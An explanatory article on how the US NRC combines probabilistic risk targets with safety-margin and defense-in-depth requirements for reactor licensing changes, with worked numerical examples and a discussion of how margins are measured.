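# Safety margins as a requirement independent of probabilistic risk targets

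## Two ways to decide whether a reactor is safe enough

A safety margin is the difference between the load engineers expect a system to bear and the load at which it fails, or a limit set below that point. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, treats the margin as a separate test. A plant owner who uses a risk calculation to justify a change must also show that sufficient margins remain, however low the calculated risk is. This expectation appears in Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the agency first published in 1998, alongside a similar one about defense in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them.

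The guide combines two methods of judging reactor safety that were developed decades apart. Both address the same hazard, which is that nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats, melts and releases radioactive material. Three physical barriers help contain this material: the metal cladding around the fuel, the sealed vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment building around them.

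### The deterministic approach

Regulators began by naming accidents and requiring plants to withstand them. The NRC's 1995 policy statement, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities*, describes this approach. The regulator assumes that equipment will break and people will make mistakes, and chooses a list of "design-basis" events. The applicant then has to show that the plant's safety systems can prevent or limit the harm from each event. In practice, the applicant calculates how the plant would respond under pessimistic assumptions and shows that the results stay within fixed limits, such as a maximum cladding temperature.

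For example, to check whether a plant can keep its cooling pumps running without electricity from the grid, the analyst assumes that the grid has gone down and that one of the plant's two emergency diesel generators does not start. The plant passes if the remaining generator can carry the load and the core stays within its limits, regardless of how often the grid is expected to fail.

The analysis can be very pessimistic. When applicants evaluate an accident with a large release of radioactive material from the fuel, they take credit only for "safety-related" equipment, which must meet special quality controls. They also use bounding assumptions instead of modeling many physical processes directly.

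This approach also relies on judgments about probability, but it doesn't put numbers on them. The NRC left rupture of the reactor vessel off the list because it considered the event too improbable, and the usual assumption that one generator fails, rather than two, is also a rough judgment about likelihood. Applicants have traditionally taken the list from the agency's review plan for large water-cooled reactors, so it fits other designs poorly. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would instead use frequency thresholds to help define design-basis events.

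A more serious weakness is that the analyst looks at one listed event at a time, with one extra failure, and so never adds up the risk from the whole plant or considers what happens if both generators fail.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that lists accident sequences and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulation* (1999), a white paper on terminology, defines risk in terms of three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? PRA addresses all three, whereas deterministic analysis explicitly addresses only the first and third.

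Nobody had systematically quantified the probabilities of reactor accidents until the government published its *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, so the NRC and its predecessor wrote most of their rules without such figures. Even after the study, the agency used probabilities only for specialized questions, such as whether nearby aircraft or floods made a site unsuitable. That changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when both major investigations recommended wider use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

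The analyst starts from an initiating event and follows it through a branching diagram, an event tree, in which each safeguard either works or fails. A second kind of diagram, the fault tree, traces the failure of a safeguard back to failures of its parts. The core of the calculation is a multiplication:

frequency of the accident = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the safeguards fail

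To put invented numbers on the grid example, suppose the plant loses grid power once in 20 years, or 0.05 times per year. Suppose also that each of the two diesel generators fails 2 percent of the time when called on, and that the core is damaged if both fail. If the two failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. Multiplying by 0.05 gives a core damage frequency of 0.00002 per year, or one accident in 50,000 years of operation.

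Now suppose that the generators share a fuel supply, and that bad fuel stops both of them once in every 500 demands. That adds 0.002 to the probability of losing both, bringing it to 0.0024. The estimated accident frequency rises sixfold, to 0.00012 per year, or one in about 8,300 years, even though the plant has the same two generators and still passes the deterministic test above. Failures with a common cause account for much of what PRA can reveal that a one-failure-at-a-time rule cannot.

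The original design-basis events did not include a "station blackout", the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant. The NRC later used PRA in writing a separate rule for it. Analysts also needed PRA to identify an accident in which reactor coolant escapes through a connected system, as members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the Commission's expert advisory panel, noted in a paper attached to the ACRS's *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999).

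A full PRA adds up a large number of such sequences. Analysts distinguish three levels of model, which a notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes. Level 1 ends with damage to the core, Level 2 continues to the release of radioactivity from the plant, and Level 3 estimates injury to the public and damage to the environment. American plants mostly stop at Level 1 and a limited version of Level 2, and two figures come out of them:

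- **Core damage frequency (CDF)** is the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. In the NRC's formal definition, the core has lost its covering of water and reflooding is not imminent.
- **Large early release frequency (LERF)** is the estimated yearly frequency of a large release of radioactivity before people nearby can be protected. Here the formal definition turns on evacuation: the release comes before the people living closest have effectively left, so that early health effects are possible.

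Multiplying the core damage frequency by the probability that the containment fails early and badly gives the large early release frequency (LERF). If that happened in one blackout out of ten, the second version of the invented plant would have a LERF of 0.000012 per year from this sequence.

In its 1999 letter, the ACRS used a CDF of one in 10,000 per reactor-year to illustrate an acceptable value, and cited one in 100,000 for LERF. The plant with independent generators is comfortably below both values. The plant with the shared fuel problem exceeds both from this one sequence alone, so the result depends on whether the analyst considered bad fuel.

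### Where the estimate can go wrong

Doubt enters a PRA in four places. In its guidance on the subject, a report numbered NUREG-1855, the NRC handles each of them differently.

Some of the uncertainty is randomness, which engineers call aleatory. No one can know in which year the grid will fail, however closely they study the plant. A frequency is a way of expressing this randomness, which is therefore not really a defect in the estimate. The other three kinds of uncertainty come from lack of knowledge, and engineers group them as epistemic.

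*Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the inputs, such as whether the generators' failure rate is really 2 percent. Serious failures are rare, so data are scarce, and maintenance records do not always show whether a fault would have stopped the machine from working in an accident. Analysts therefore give each input a range of values with probabilities attached, and carry the ranges through the calculation.

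The two generators are of the same make, so the same true failure rate applies to both. Suppose that rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 3 percent. The probability of losing both generators is then either 0.0001 or 0.0009, which averages 0.0005. This is a quarter more than the 0.0004 we get, as before, by squaring the average rate of 2 percent. The NRC calls this effect the state-of-knowledge correlation, and most PRA software can account for it.

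*Model uncertainty* arises where specialists have no agreed way to represent something. The agency's examples include how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave once their cooling fails, and whether equipment keeps working in a room that has lost its cooling. Sometimes specialists are unsure even whether a given emergency requires one pump or two. Analysts usually rerun the model under different assumptions to see whether the answer changes enough to affect the decision.

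The last kind, *completeness uncertainty*, comes from failures that the model leaves out. Many omissions are deliberate. A plant may have no earthquake model, or none for periods when the reactor is shut down. Aging and organizational failings are usually left out because analysts have not agreed on how to include them. In 1999 the ACRS cited fire models that covered burned cables but not smoke. A model of a single reactor also misses accidents that affect neighboring reactors together. The NRC's study of a two-reactor site estimated the frequency of core damage in both reactors at about 10 percent of the single-reactor frequency, with earthquakes the largest contributor.

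Completeness uncertainty differs from the other kinds in that it can only make the risk estimate too low, whereas a wrong input can push it up or down. The estimate is a sum of accident frequencies, so leaving out an accident can only reduce it. Pessimism elsewhere in the model may offset the gap, but nobody can be sure that it does. If analysts know what they have left out, they can use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the omission is too small to matter. They cannot do this for an accident that no one has thought of. For those accidents, NUREG-1855 directs decision-makers to other methods, such as safety margins.

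None of this justifies returning to deterministic analysis alone. The people who drew up the lists of design-basis events also had large gaps in their knowledge, and they compensated with requirements they hoped were conservative. As the Commission observed in 1995, PRA often exposed these gaps but did not create them.

### Risk-informed, not risk-based

By the mid-1990s the NRC could use probabilistic risk assessment to find both dangers its rules didn't cover and rules that were stricter than safety required. But staff were using it inconsistently, and the Commission's 1995 policy statement was meant to settle how much they should rely on it.

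The Commission directed staff to increase the use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, in a way that "complements the NRC's deterministic approach" and supports defense in depth. Staff could use PRA to remove "unnecessary conservatism" and, where appropriate, to support new requirements. Existing rules remained binding until the agency revised them. The Commission also wanted evaluations to be as realistic as practicable, whereas the older practice had been to assume the worst.

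The Commission received seventeen letters on the draft, twelve of which explicitly supported greater use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). One commenter saw a bias toward deregulation, while another feared a new layer of regulation on top of the old. The Commission replied that it did not intend to replace traditional defense in depth with PRA. When a commenter asked that each plant's own PRA count in decisions about retrofits, the Commission agreed, on the understanding that staff would combine it with deterministic considerations where these were relevant.

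In 1995 the Commission was still using the term "risk-based" loosely, as when it welcomed "risk-based regulatory initiatives" from industry. Its white paper four years later made the distinction that the agency has used since. A *risk-based* decision rests solely on the numerical results of a risk assessment, while a *risk-informed* decision also weighs other factors, including engineering judgment, defense in depth and safety margins. The Commission endorsed the risk-informed approach and declined to endorse the risk-based one, although it still allowed probabilistic calculations to show compliance with particular criteria, such as limits on radiation dose.

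The Commission wrote that a risk-based approach would rely on risk assessments more heavily "than is currently practicable for reactors", because of uncertainties such as completeness. The word "currently" allows that this could change. If the only objection is that today's models are incomplete, it should weaken as models improve, and a good enough PRA might one day be enough to justify a decision by itself. But any other reason for wanting margins would remain even with better models. The 1999 definition is compatible with either view.

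Margins and backup systems are expensive, and an owner who can show that one of them adds almost nothing to safety can fairly object to paying for it. In an NRC press release announcing the July 2026 proposal, Chairman Ho Nieh said that it strips out rigid frameworks and "unnecessary conservatism", a phrase the Commission used in 1995. If an owner's risk analysis is well done, reviewers accept it, and the CDF and LERF are comfortably low, what reason remains to require anything more?

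## What Regulatory Guide 1.174 requires

The NRC says it wants more than a low risk estimate because the estimates are uncertain and because people keep finding new safety problems in reactors. It gives both reasons in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), which is the current version of Regulatory Guide 1.174. The guide is for owners of light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water, who want to change a plant's "licensing basis", the rules, license conditions, commitments and safety analyses that the plant operates under. For example, an owner might want to test certain valves less often or keep a pump out of service for longer during repairs.

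The agency chose to allow only small increases in risk, and only where enough defense in depth and safety margin remain. It must ensure "adequate protection" of the public whatever the cost, but it considered a looser policy for measures that go beyond that level. In theory, it could let owners drop any of these that did little to reduce risk or cost more than they were worth. More precise models of known accidents would not do much about new safety problems, because they can't be used to predict them.

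### The five principles

The NRC expects a proposed change to meet five principles:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the owner is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. It "is consistent with the defense-in-depth philosophy".
3. It "maintains sufficient safety margins".
4. If it increases risk, the increase is small and consistent with the intent of the Commission's safety goals.
5. The owner monitors its effects after making it.

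The safety goals in the fourth principle date from 1986. They define an acceptable risk from a nuclear plant as 0.1 percent of the other risks the public faces. Few plants have a model that estimates deaths, so CDF stands in for the risk of fatal cancer and LERF for the risk of early death.

The owner uses the PRA to show that the change meets the fourth principle. The NRC encourages using it to help with the others too, but the owner has to show that the change meets all five. The agency writes that none of the analyses "is sufficient in and of itself".

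An owner can, however, win approval without submitting any risk figures, although a risk estimate is never enough by itself. If a proposal fits positions that NRC staff have already approved, the staff generally decide on traditional engineering grounds alone. If it goes beyond those positions, the staff may ask for risk information, but the owner can decline, and the staff then judge whether the engineering case is strong enough. They press harder for risk information when new information suggests that the change could substantially increase risk.

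Most of the guide's engineering advice concerns defense in depth. The NRC counts four layers: a robust design that avoids trouble, systems that prevent core damage when trouble comes anyway, a containment for the radioactive material if they fail, and siting and emergency plans that protect the public from a release. The owner checks how the change affects these layers under seven headings:

- the balance among the layers
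- reliance on procedures and programs in place of equipment
- redundancy, independence and diversity of systems
- protection against common-cause failures
- the multiple barriers around the fuel
- protection against human error
- the intent of the plant's design criteria

The owner of the plant with two diesel generators might want to retire one and train a crew to connect a portable generator instead. Even if the PRA showed that the crew had a high probability of success, the NRC could object under the second heading, because it may consider reliance on a program excessive when the program replaces an engineered way of performing a safety function. The owner also can't defend the balance among the layers with PRA results alone, because the model leaves out failures that no one has foreseen.

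A change passes if it has no significant effect under any of the seven headings, or no significant effect across all seven together. Specialists disagree about whether defense in depth is a basic requirement or a way to compensate for uncertainty, but an owner has to satisfy the principle either way.

Monitoring, the fifth principle, guards against mistakes in the analysis. The NRC worries most about changes that relax the same requirement for a whole class of equipment. If a plant tests all its motor-driven valves less often, they may all begin to stick, and the failure rate assumed in the PRA will then be too low. The owner is supposed to notice this and correct it well before it endangers anyone. When the analysis is less certain, the NRC expects the owner to introduce the change more slowly, in phases.

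### How small an increase has to be

The numerical guidelines cover both the increase in risk and the plant's total risk. The LERF values are a tenth of the CDF values.

| Increase in CDF, per reactor-year | Increase in LERF, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Very small: the NRC considers it without requiring a calculation of total risk |
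| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Small: the NRC considers it only if total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 and total LERF below 1 in 100,000 |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | The NRC would not normally consider it |

A request has to satisfy both the CDF and the LERF guidelines. For the plant with two independent generators, the blackout sequence had a CDF of 0.00002 per year. If that were the plant's entire risk, the owner could propose an increase of up to 0.00001. The version with the shared fuel problem had a CDF of 0.00012, which is above the limit on total CDF, so its owner could ask only for very small increases. If the total were considerably above the limit, the NRC would want the owner to look for ways to reduce it.

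Ten changes that each raise the risk by just under one in a million would together raise it by almost one in 100,000, so the NRC wants the cumulative effect tracked. Owners may bundle related changes so that an improvement offsets a loss. But they should not accept more risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, in return for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The guide doesn't explain this restriction. Presumably one reason is that estimates for rare events are less reliable, so the increase in risk would be more certain than the reduction.

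The NRC describes the boundaries in the table as "intentionally blurry". Its reviewers examine a request more closely as the results approach a boundary, and an owner whose results cross one can still argue that the model was too pessimistic or left out some benefit.

### What counts as a sufficient margin

The NRC spends about ten pages of the guide on defense in depth and two short paragraphs on safety margins. Under those paragraphs, margins are sufficient when the change passes two tests:

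- The plant still meets the relevant engineering codes and standards, or alternatives that the NRC has approved.
- The plant's safety analyses still meet the acceptance criteria in its licensing basis. If the owner proposes revisions, they must leave enough margin to cover uncertainty in the analysis and data.

Engineering codes typically keep the permitted load on a part well below the load that would break it, so a plant that meets them already has some margin. Acceptance criteria work similarly. The NRC's regulations directly impose one of the best known, a limit of 2,200°F on the temperature of the fuel cladding after a loss of coolant. Much above that temperature, the metal reacts rapidly with steam, giving off more heat and becoming brittle.

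Owners may use other, equivalent guidelines. Neither test specifies how far below a limit the calculated result has to be.

### A low risk and a thin margin

The margin tests and the risk guidelines can give different results for the same change. Suppose a plant's diesel generators must be ready 10 seconds after the grid fails. Fast starts wear out the engines, so the owner asks to extend the time to 20 seconds. The delay matters most if a large coolant pipe breaks just as the grid fails, because the emergency pumps then have no power while the core heats up.

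Say that a large pipe breaks once in 100,000 years, and that the grid fails at the same time in one case out of a hundred:

0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 per year

This is one in 10 million. The most pessimistic assumption is that the extra 10 seconds turns every one of these events from a safe shutdown into a damaged core. CDF then rises by one in 10 million, a tenth of the level below which an increase counts as very small. If the containment fails early in one case out of ten, LERF rises by one in 100 million, also a tenth of its threshold. The change would satisfy the risk guidelines even if the slower diesels were useless in this accident.

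In the deterministic analysis, the engineer assumes that the pipe has broken and the grid has failed, and calculates what happens to the fuel. Suppose the peak cladding temperature rises from 1,900°F with the old start time to 2,170°F with the new one. The change uses up 270 of the 300 degrees below the 2,200°F limit, but it still passes both margin tests as written if the plant meets its codes and standards.

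Whether 30 degrees is enough depends on how the owner calculated it. If the method was deliberately pessimistic, the fuel would probably stay much cooler in a real accident than calculated. A more realistic method could be off by more than 30 degrees, which would matter unless the owner had already allowed for that error. A reviewer would also want to know whether a slightly longer delay or a slightly different break would push the temperature over the limit. The guide leaves these questions to the reviewer's judgment.

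If the result were 2,230°F instead, the change would violate a regulation and fail the second margin test, so it would be unacceptable under the guide despite the tiny increase in CDF. The CDF figure would stay the same, because the analyst had already assumed that the core was lost every time. The owner would have to shorten the delay, improve the calculation, or seek an exemption and justify a different limit.

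The owner could reasonably object to this outcome, because gentler starts might make the diesels more reliable in ordinary blackouts, which are far more common than a pipe break combined with a grid failure. If each generator's chance of failing fell from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, the CDF from blackouts at the plant with independent generators would drop by about 0.000002 per year, roughly twenty times the increase from the pipe-break accident even under the analyst's worst assumption. The PRA would show that the plant was safer overall, but the plant would still fail the margin test. The owner can count the benefit in the risk estimate but cannot use it to justify exceeding the temperature limit.

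The five principles can also lead to different conclusions when the facts about a plant are uncertain, as they did in 2001 when NRC staff applied them to Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor with suspected cracks.

### Guidance, and a rule that goes further

Plant owners don't have to follow Regulatory Guide 1.174. Like all NRC regulatory guides, it describes one acceptable method, and the NRC will accept another that supports the findings needed to issue or continue a license. The NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), which announced the first version, called the guide "a method acceptable to the NRC staff" for owners who chose to support their requests with risk information.

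Owners may use other methods, but they have practical reasons to follow the guide. An owner who wants to amend a license needs the NRC's approval and has to justify the analysis behind the request. The guide tells the owner what reviewers will look for. Other methods can be slower. The NRC warns that using a different approach to show that the PRA is good enough may lead to a broader review or lower priority.

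Some margins are also legally binding without the guide. The 2,200°F limit is a regulation, so an owner who prefers another way of judging risk must still meet it or obtain an exemption. The guide adds the general expectation that margins stay sufficient wherever a change affects them, including where the limit appears only in a plant's own safety analysis.

The NRC has written this expectation into law for changes that relax the "special treatment" requirements on safety-related equipment, which include quality controls, testing and paperwork. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) created section 50.69 of its regulations, which lets an owner sort equipment by its importance to safety and relax these requirements for safety-related items found to be of little importance.

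An owner who uses this option must meet conditions very similar to the guide's principles. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the sorting process must "maintain defense-in-depth". It must also include evaluations that give reasonable confidence that the less important safety-related items keep "sufficient safety margins" and that any increases in CDF and LERF are small. The option is voluntary, but its conditions bind anyone who uses it. An owner can propose an alternative to the method in a regulatory guide, but normally needs an exemption to avoid a condition in a regulation.

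Section 50.69 makes the margin requirement more enforceable but not much more precise, because it doesn't define "sufficient". For applications that sort equipment in this way, the NRC tells its reviewers to follow the guide's acceptance guidelines for each principle, unless the owner proposes equivalent ones.

### Revisions since 1998

The NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, an online list of its guides, gives four versions: the original of July 1998 and revisions in November 2002, May 2011 and January 2018. The third revision, which took the longest, followed a March 2011 instruction from the Commission that its staff describe defense in depth more precisely. The instruction arose from a debate over whether emergency pumps could rely on the pressure that builds up in the containment during an accident. If they do, a leak in the containment can also disable core cooling, so one failure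 weakens two layers of protection.

Staff issued a draft for comment in 2012, the Commission repeated its instruction in 2016, and another draft followed in 2017. The final version expanded the advice on defense in depth. The Federal Register notice announcing it, also titled *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), lists other changes, including more discussion of uncertainty, updated charts for the numerical guidelines and new material on how the guide applies to new reactors, but none of the changes it lists concerns safety margins.

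The 2018 version was still current in mid-2026. It was the latest on the NRC's list in February, and the ACRS cited it in July. But President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026 would change how owners use the guide's ideas. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting in August, gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final rule. The proposed rule is separate from Part 53, a licensing framework for new reactors.

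One provision would let owners propose risk-informed alternatives to the acceptance criteria in existing regulations without seeking an exemption. The owner of the plant that reached 2,230°F could presumably use it to propose a different temperature limit. The alternative would have to provide the same level of safety, whereas an exemption only has to avoid undue risk. The ACRS letter *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) notes that the proposal also keeps the requirements for defense in depth and sufficient margins.

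The proposal would also affect who judges the margins. Section 50.59 of the regulations already lets owners make some changes without asking the NRC, provided that the changes cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The proposal would let owners use a PRA to show this. A change would have to increase CDF by less than 5 in 10 million per year and LERF by less than 5 in 100 million per year. Both figures are half the level that Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats as very small, and the limits on total risk would match those in the guide.

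Owners would still have to maintain sufficient margins, but they would judge for themselves what is sufficient. The ACRS pointed out that the draft guidance covers the PRA and the permitted frequencies in detail but gives few criteria for margins, calling for little more than "documentation and justification of how safety margins are maintained". The committee said that deciding whether margins are maintained takes "significant qualitative judgment", which NRC staff currently check when they review a request under Regulatory Guide 1.174. It supported the new approach but recommended that the NRC focus its early audits on how owners assess margins and defense in depth, and adjust the guidance if the audits find problems.

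## How safety margins are defined and measured

An owner or reviewer must decide what to measure before judging whether a margin is sufficient. Engineers use "margin" for at least three quantities, and a change to a plant can shrink one without affecting the others.

### Load, limit and capacity

The load is the demand an accident places on a barrier or component, such as the temperature the fuel cladding reaches, and the capacity is the demand at which the barrier or component fails. Regulators rarely know the capacity exactly, so they set the safety limit at a value they believe is below it.

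Safety margin can be measured as two distances, one from the load to the limit and one from the limit to failure. Suppose the cladding reaches 1,900°F in an accident (the load), the limit is 2,200°F, and the metal would fail at 2,500°F. Each distance is then 300 degrees. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007), written by a task group of regulators and researchers from fifteen countries, treats the first distance as the plant owner's to use and the second as the regulator's to control. The owner can use up the first by raising the reactor's power, but only the regulator can reduce the second, by raising the limit.

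The tests in Regulatory Guide 1.174 follow roughly the same division, since an owner may come very close to a limit but must justify changing it. The task group used "safety margin" to mean the distance from the limit to failure, and warned that specialists often use the term for different distances without realizing it.

The third quantity is the probability that the load exceeds the capacity. *The RISMC Approach to Perform Advanced PRA Analyses* (Mandelli, Smith and colleagues, 2014) calls this a probabilistic margin, and uses "deterministic margin" for the difference or ratio between capacity and load. The term "probabilistic margin" is awkward because a larger value means a less safe plant.

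### From a distance to a probability

The load varies with factors such as how much heat the fuel gives off and how fast water escapes through the break, and the capacity varies from one piece of metal to the next. Engineers therefore describe each by a mean and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean.

The barrier fails when capacity minus load is less than zero. The mean of this difference is just the gap between the two means. If load and capacity vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the summed variances. Dividing the gap by this spread gives a measure of margin that has no units:

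M = (mean capacity − mean load) / √(load SD² + capacity SD²)

The margin M is the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. Civil engineers developed this measure for structures, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls it the "margin to damage". If load and capacity both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), their difference does too, and M alone determines the probability of failure, which is about 2.3 percent when M is 2, 0.13 percent when M is 3 and 0.003 percent when M is 4.

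### Two designs with the same failure probability

M combines the gap and the uncertainty into one number, so very different designs can have the same M. In the invented example below, Design B has twice the gap and twice the uncertainty of Design A.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean load | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean capacity | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Standard deviation of load | 50 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of capacity | 40 | 80 |
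| Combined standard deviation | 64 | 128 |
| M | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Probability of failure | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Probability of failure if the mean load is really 1,150 | 22% | 2.5% |

For Design A, the combined standard deviation is √(50² + 40²), or about 64, and 200 divided by 64 is 3.12. Each design fails about 9 times in 10,000, so a reviewer who saw only that figure would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

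Suppose the analysts left something out and the true mean load is 150 higher than they calculated. The gap in Design A shrinks from 200 to 50, which is less than one combined standard deviation, and the design fails about 22 percent of the time. Design B still has a gap of 250, nearly two standard deviations, and fails about 2.5 percent of the time. The same mistake makes A roughly nine times as likely to fail as B.

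A second standard measure, "loading roughness", is the load's standard deviation divided by the combined standard deviation. It is 0.78 for both designs, so the reviewer needs the gap in its original units to tell them apart.

B's advantage depends on the mistake being the same size in both designs. B's wider spread may mean that its engineers understand the load less well, so their mistakes may also be larger. If they had underestimated the load by 300 instead of 150, B would fail 22 percent of the time too. The extra distance helps against errors unrelated to the stated uncertainty, such as a heat source that nobody included.

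The figure of 9 in 10,000 also depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. Failures happen far from the average, where engineers have the least data and the true distribution may have a quite different shape. If we know only the means and standard deviations and assume nothing about the shape, we can conclude from a standard inequality only that the probability of failure is at most 1/(1 + M²). With M at 3.12, this upper limit is about 9 in 100, a hundred times higher than the bell-curve figure.

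### How engineers calculate the load

The distance from load to limit also depends on how the engineer calculates the load. When American regulators wrote their rules for loss-of-coolant accidents in the 1970s, they knew little about the physics and required pessimistic assumptions at almost every step. The results were reassuring, but according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, they couldn't be used to determine a plant's actual distance from the limit. Engineers also couldn't prove that combining pessimistic assumptions always produces a pessimistic answer, because a plant's response isn't proportional to changes in its conditions.

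The modern alternative, "best estimate plus uncertainty", uses realistic physics to calculate a range of results. In one common version, the engineer draws the uncertain inputs at random, runs the simulation 59 times and takes the highest temperature. Each run has a 95 percent chance of falling below the 95th percentile of all possible temperatures, so the chance that all 59 do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 percent. The engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the highest temperature is at or above the 95th percentile, and 59 is the fewest runs that give this confidence.

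Realistic methods have also let owners increase plant output. In several cases, owners could not meet the limits at higher output using the old pessimistic methods, so they switched to newer ones. People in the industry often called this "liberating" margin, but the task group objected that the plant itself ended up closer to the limit.

Suppose a pessimistic method gives a cladding temperature of 2,170°F and a realistic one gives 1,800°F for the same plant, where the limit is 2,200°F. The owner adopts the realistic method and raises the power until it gives 2,100°F. The reported distance to the limit has grown from 30 degrees to 100, although the cladding would now be 300 degrees hotter in a real accident. A reviewer can compare two distances only if the engineers calculated them the same way.

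A margin stated as a distance is also hard to interpret without its uncertainty. The task group's report gives the example of the pumps that recirculate spilled water through the reactor after a pipe break. Debris can clog the screen in front of the pumps and lower their inlet pressure until they stop working properly. Engineers express the spare pressure in feet of water. In the example, uncertainty, mostly about the water's temperature, spread the results over about 15 feet in either direction. An analyst who assumed an average temperature and reported a margin of 0.4 feet would in effect be reporting a 50 percent chance of failure.

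### Adding up margins across accidents

In 2003 the Nuclear Energy Agency, which coordinates nuclear safety research among mostly wealthy countries, set up a task group to find a way to measure how several changes made at once affect a plant's safety margins. The group's main concern was that a plant might raise its power, leave fuel in the reactor longer and extend its operating life, meeting every regulation each time, and still lose more margin than the separate reviews suggested. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which published its own report on the margins of operating reactors that year, also took part.

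The group began with the accident sequences in a PRA. An ordinary PRA labels each sequence as either a success or core damage. The group instead asked how likely the load was to exceed the safety limit in each sequence, given the uncertainty in the calculation, and added up the results:

exceedance frequency = sum over all sequences of (frequency of the sequence × probability that the load exceeds the limit in it)

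This method counts a barrier as lost once the load passes the limit, even though the barrier would probably survive a little longer. The group called this potentially the most contentious step. Part of its defense was that measuring how fuel or containments actually fail would be extremely expensive. It also pointed out that regulators set limits low partly to allow for "unknown unknowns", which can undermine a risk calculation as much as any other kind.

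In the report's simplest example, an owner wants to test an emergency cooling system less often and reduce the amount of water it can inject. Less testing makes the system fail more often. With less water, the fuel is more likely to exceed its temperature limit in the sequence in question. The report calculates the two changes together, but it is useful to separate them:

| | Frequency of the sequence, per year | Probability of exceeding the limit | Exceedance frequency, per year |
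|---|---|---|---|
| Before the changes | 0.00005 | 50% | 0.000025 |
| Less testing only | 0.00006 | 50% | 0.00003 |
| Less water only | 0.00005 | 75% | 0.0000375 |
| Both changes | 0.00006 | 75% | 0.000045 |

Separately, the changes add 0.000005 and 0.0000125, which sum to 0.0000175. Made together, they add 0.00002, because the reduced water supply also affects the extra failures caused by less testing. The group was worried about this effect. The combined increase is also twice the level above which the NRC would not normally consider a request.

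The sum can also show where margin matters most. In the example with the clogged screens, the analysts replaced a 125-square-foot screen with one of 1,100 square feet. The chance of losing the pumps fell from 70 percent to 18 percent after a large pipe break, and from 8 percent to zero after a small one. The total reduction in core damage frequency was about 0.00004 per year, and small breaks accounted for about three quarters of it because they were 80 times as frequent as large ones in the model. An engineer who studied only the large break, as traditional analysis encourages, would have missed most of the benefit. The group warned, however, that the model was too simplified to support conclusions about real plants.

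### What the total can miss

Exceedance frequency rises only when some of the possible loads exceed the limit. If a power increase raises the cladding temperature in an accident from 1,472°F to 1,562°F, and the uncertainty is small, the temperature stays far below the 2,200°F limit and the exceedance frequency doesn't change. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledged that some specialists would call this a loss of margin. Judging whether such a loss is acceptable would require new criteria, which the agency left for others to develop.

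In one of its trials, the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety measured this kind of change anyway, for a plan to raise the power of the Kori 3 reactor by 4.5 percent. Its analysts varied five uncertain inputs, ran 59 simulations of each accident sequence and divided the distance to the limit by the standard deviation of the results. This is the formula for M with a fixed limit in place of an uncertain capacity.

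| Accident | Average peak temperature, before and after | Standard deviation, before and after | Distance to the limit in standard deviations, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large pipe break | 1,557°F, 1,579°F | 11°F, 13°F | 59, 47 |
| Small break, emergency cooling works | 1,136°F, 1,220°F | 5°F, 10°F | 196, 99 |
| Small break, high-pressure injection fails early | 1,506°F, 1,629°F | 135°F, 175°F | 5.1, 3.3 |

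The analysts concluded that the plant would keep an adequate margin because the temperatures all stayed well below the limit. The values in the first two rows are so large that a reader can learn little from them about the real chance of failure. On a bell curve, a distance of 47 standard deviations would imply a probability with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point, and no engineer knows a reactor well enough to support such a figure. The standard deviation covers only the five inputs that the analysts chose to vary, so it leaves out most of the ways the calculation could be wrong.

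For the sequence in the last row, the probability of exceeding the limit rises from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 1,900 if the temperatures follow a bell curve, though 59 simulations are too few to check the curve that far out. The sequence has a frequency of only about 0.00000015 per year, so even the higher probability adds less than 1 in 10 billion per year to the total. The analysts also averaged the small-break margins, weighting each sequence by its frequency, and got 196 before the power increase and 98 after. The sequence closest to the limit has almost no effect on that average.

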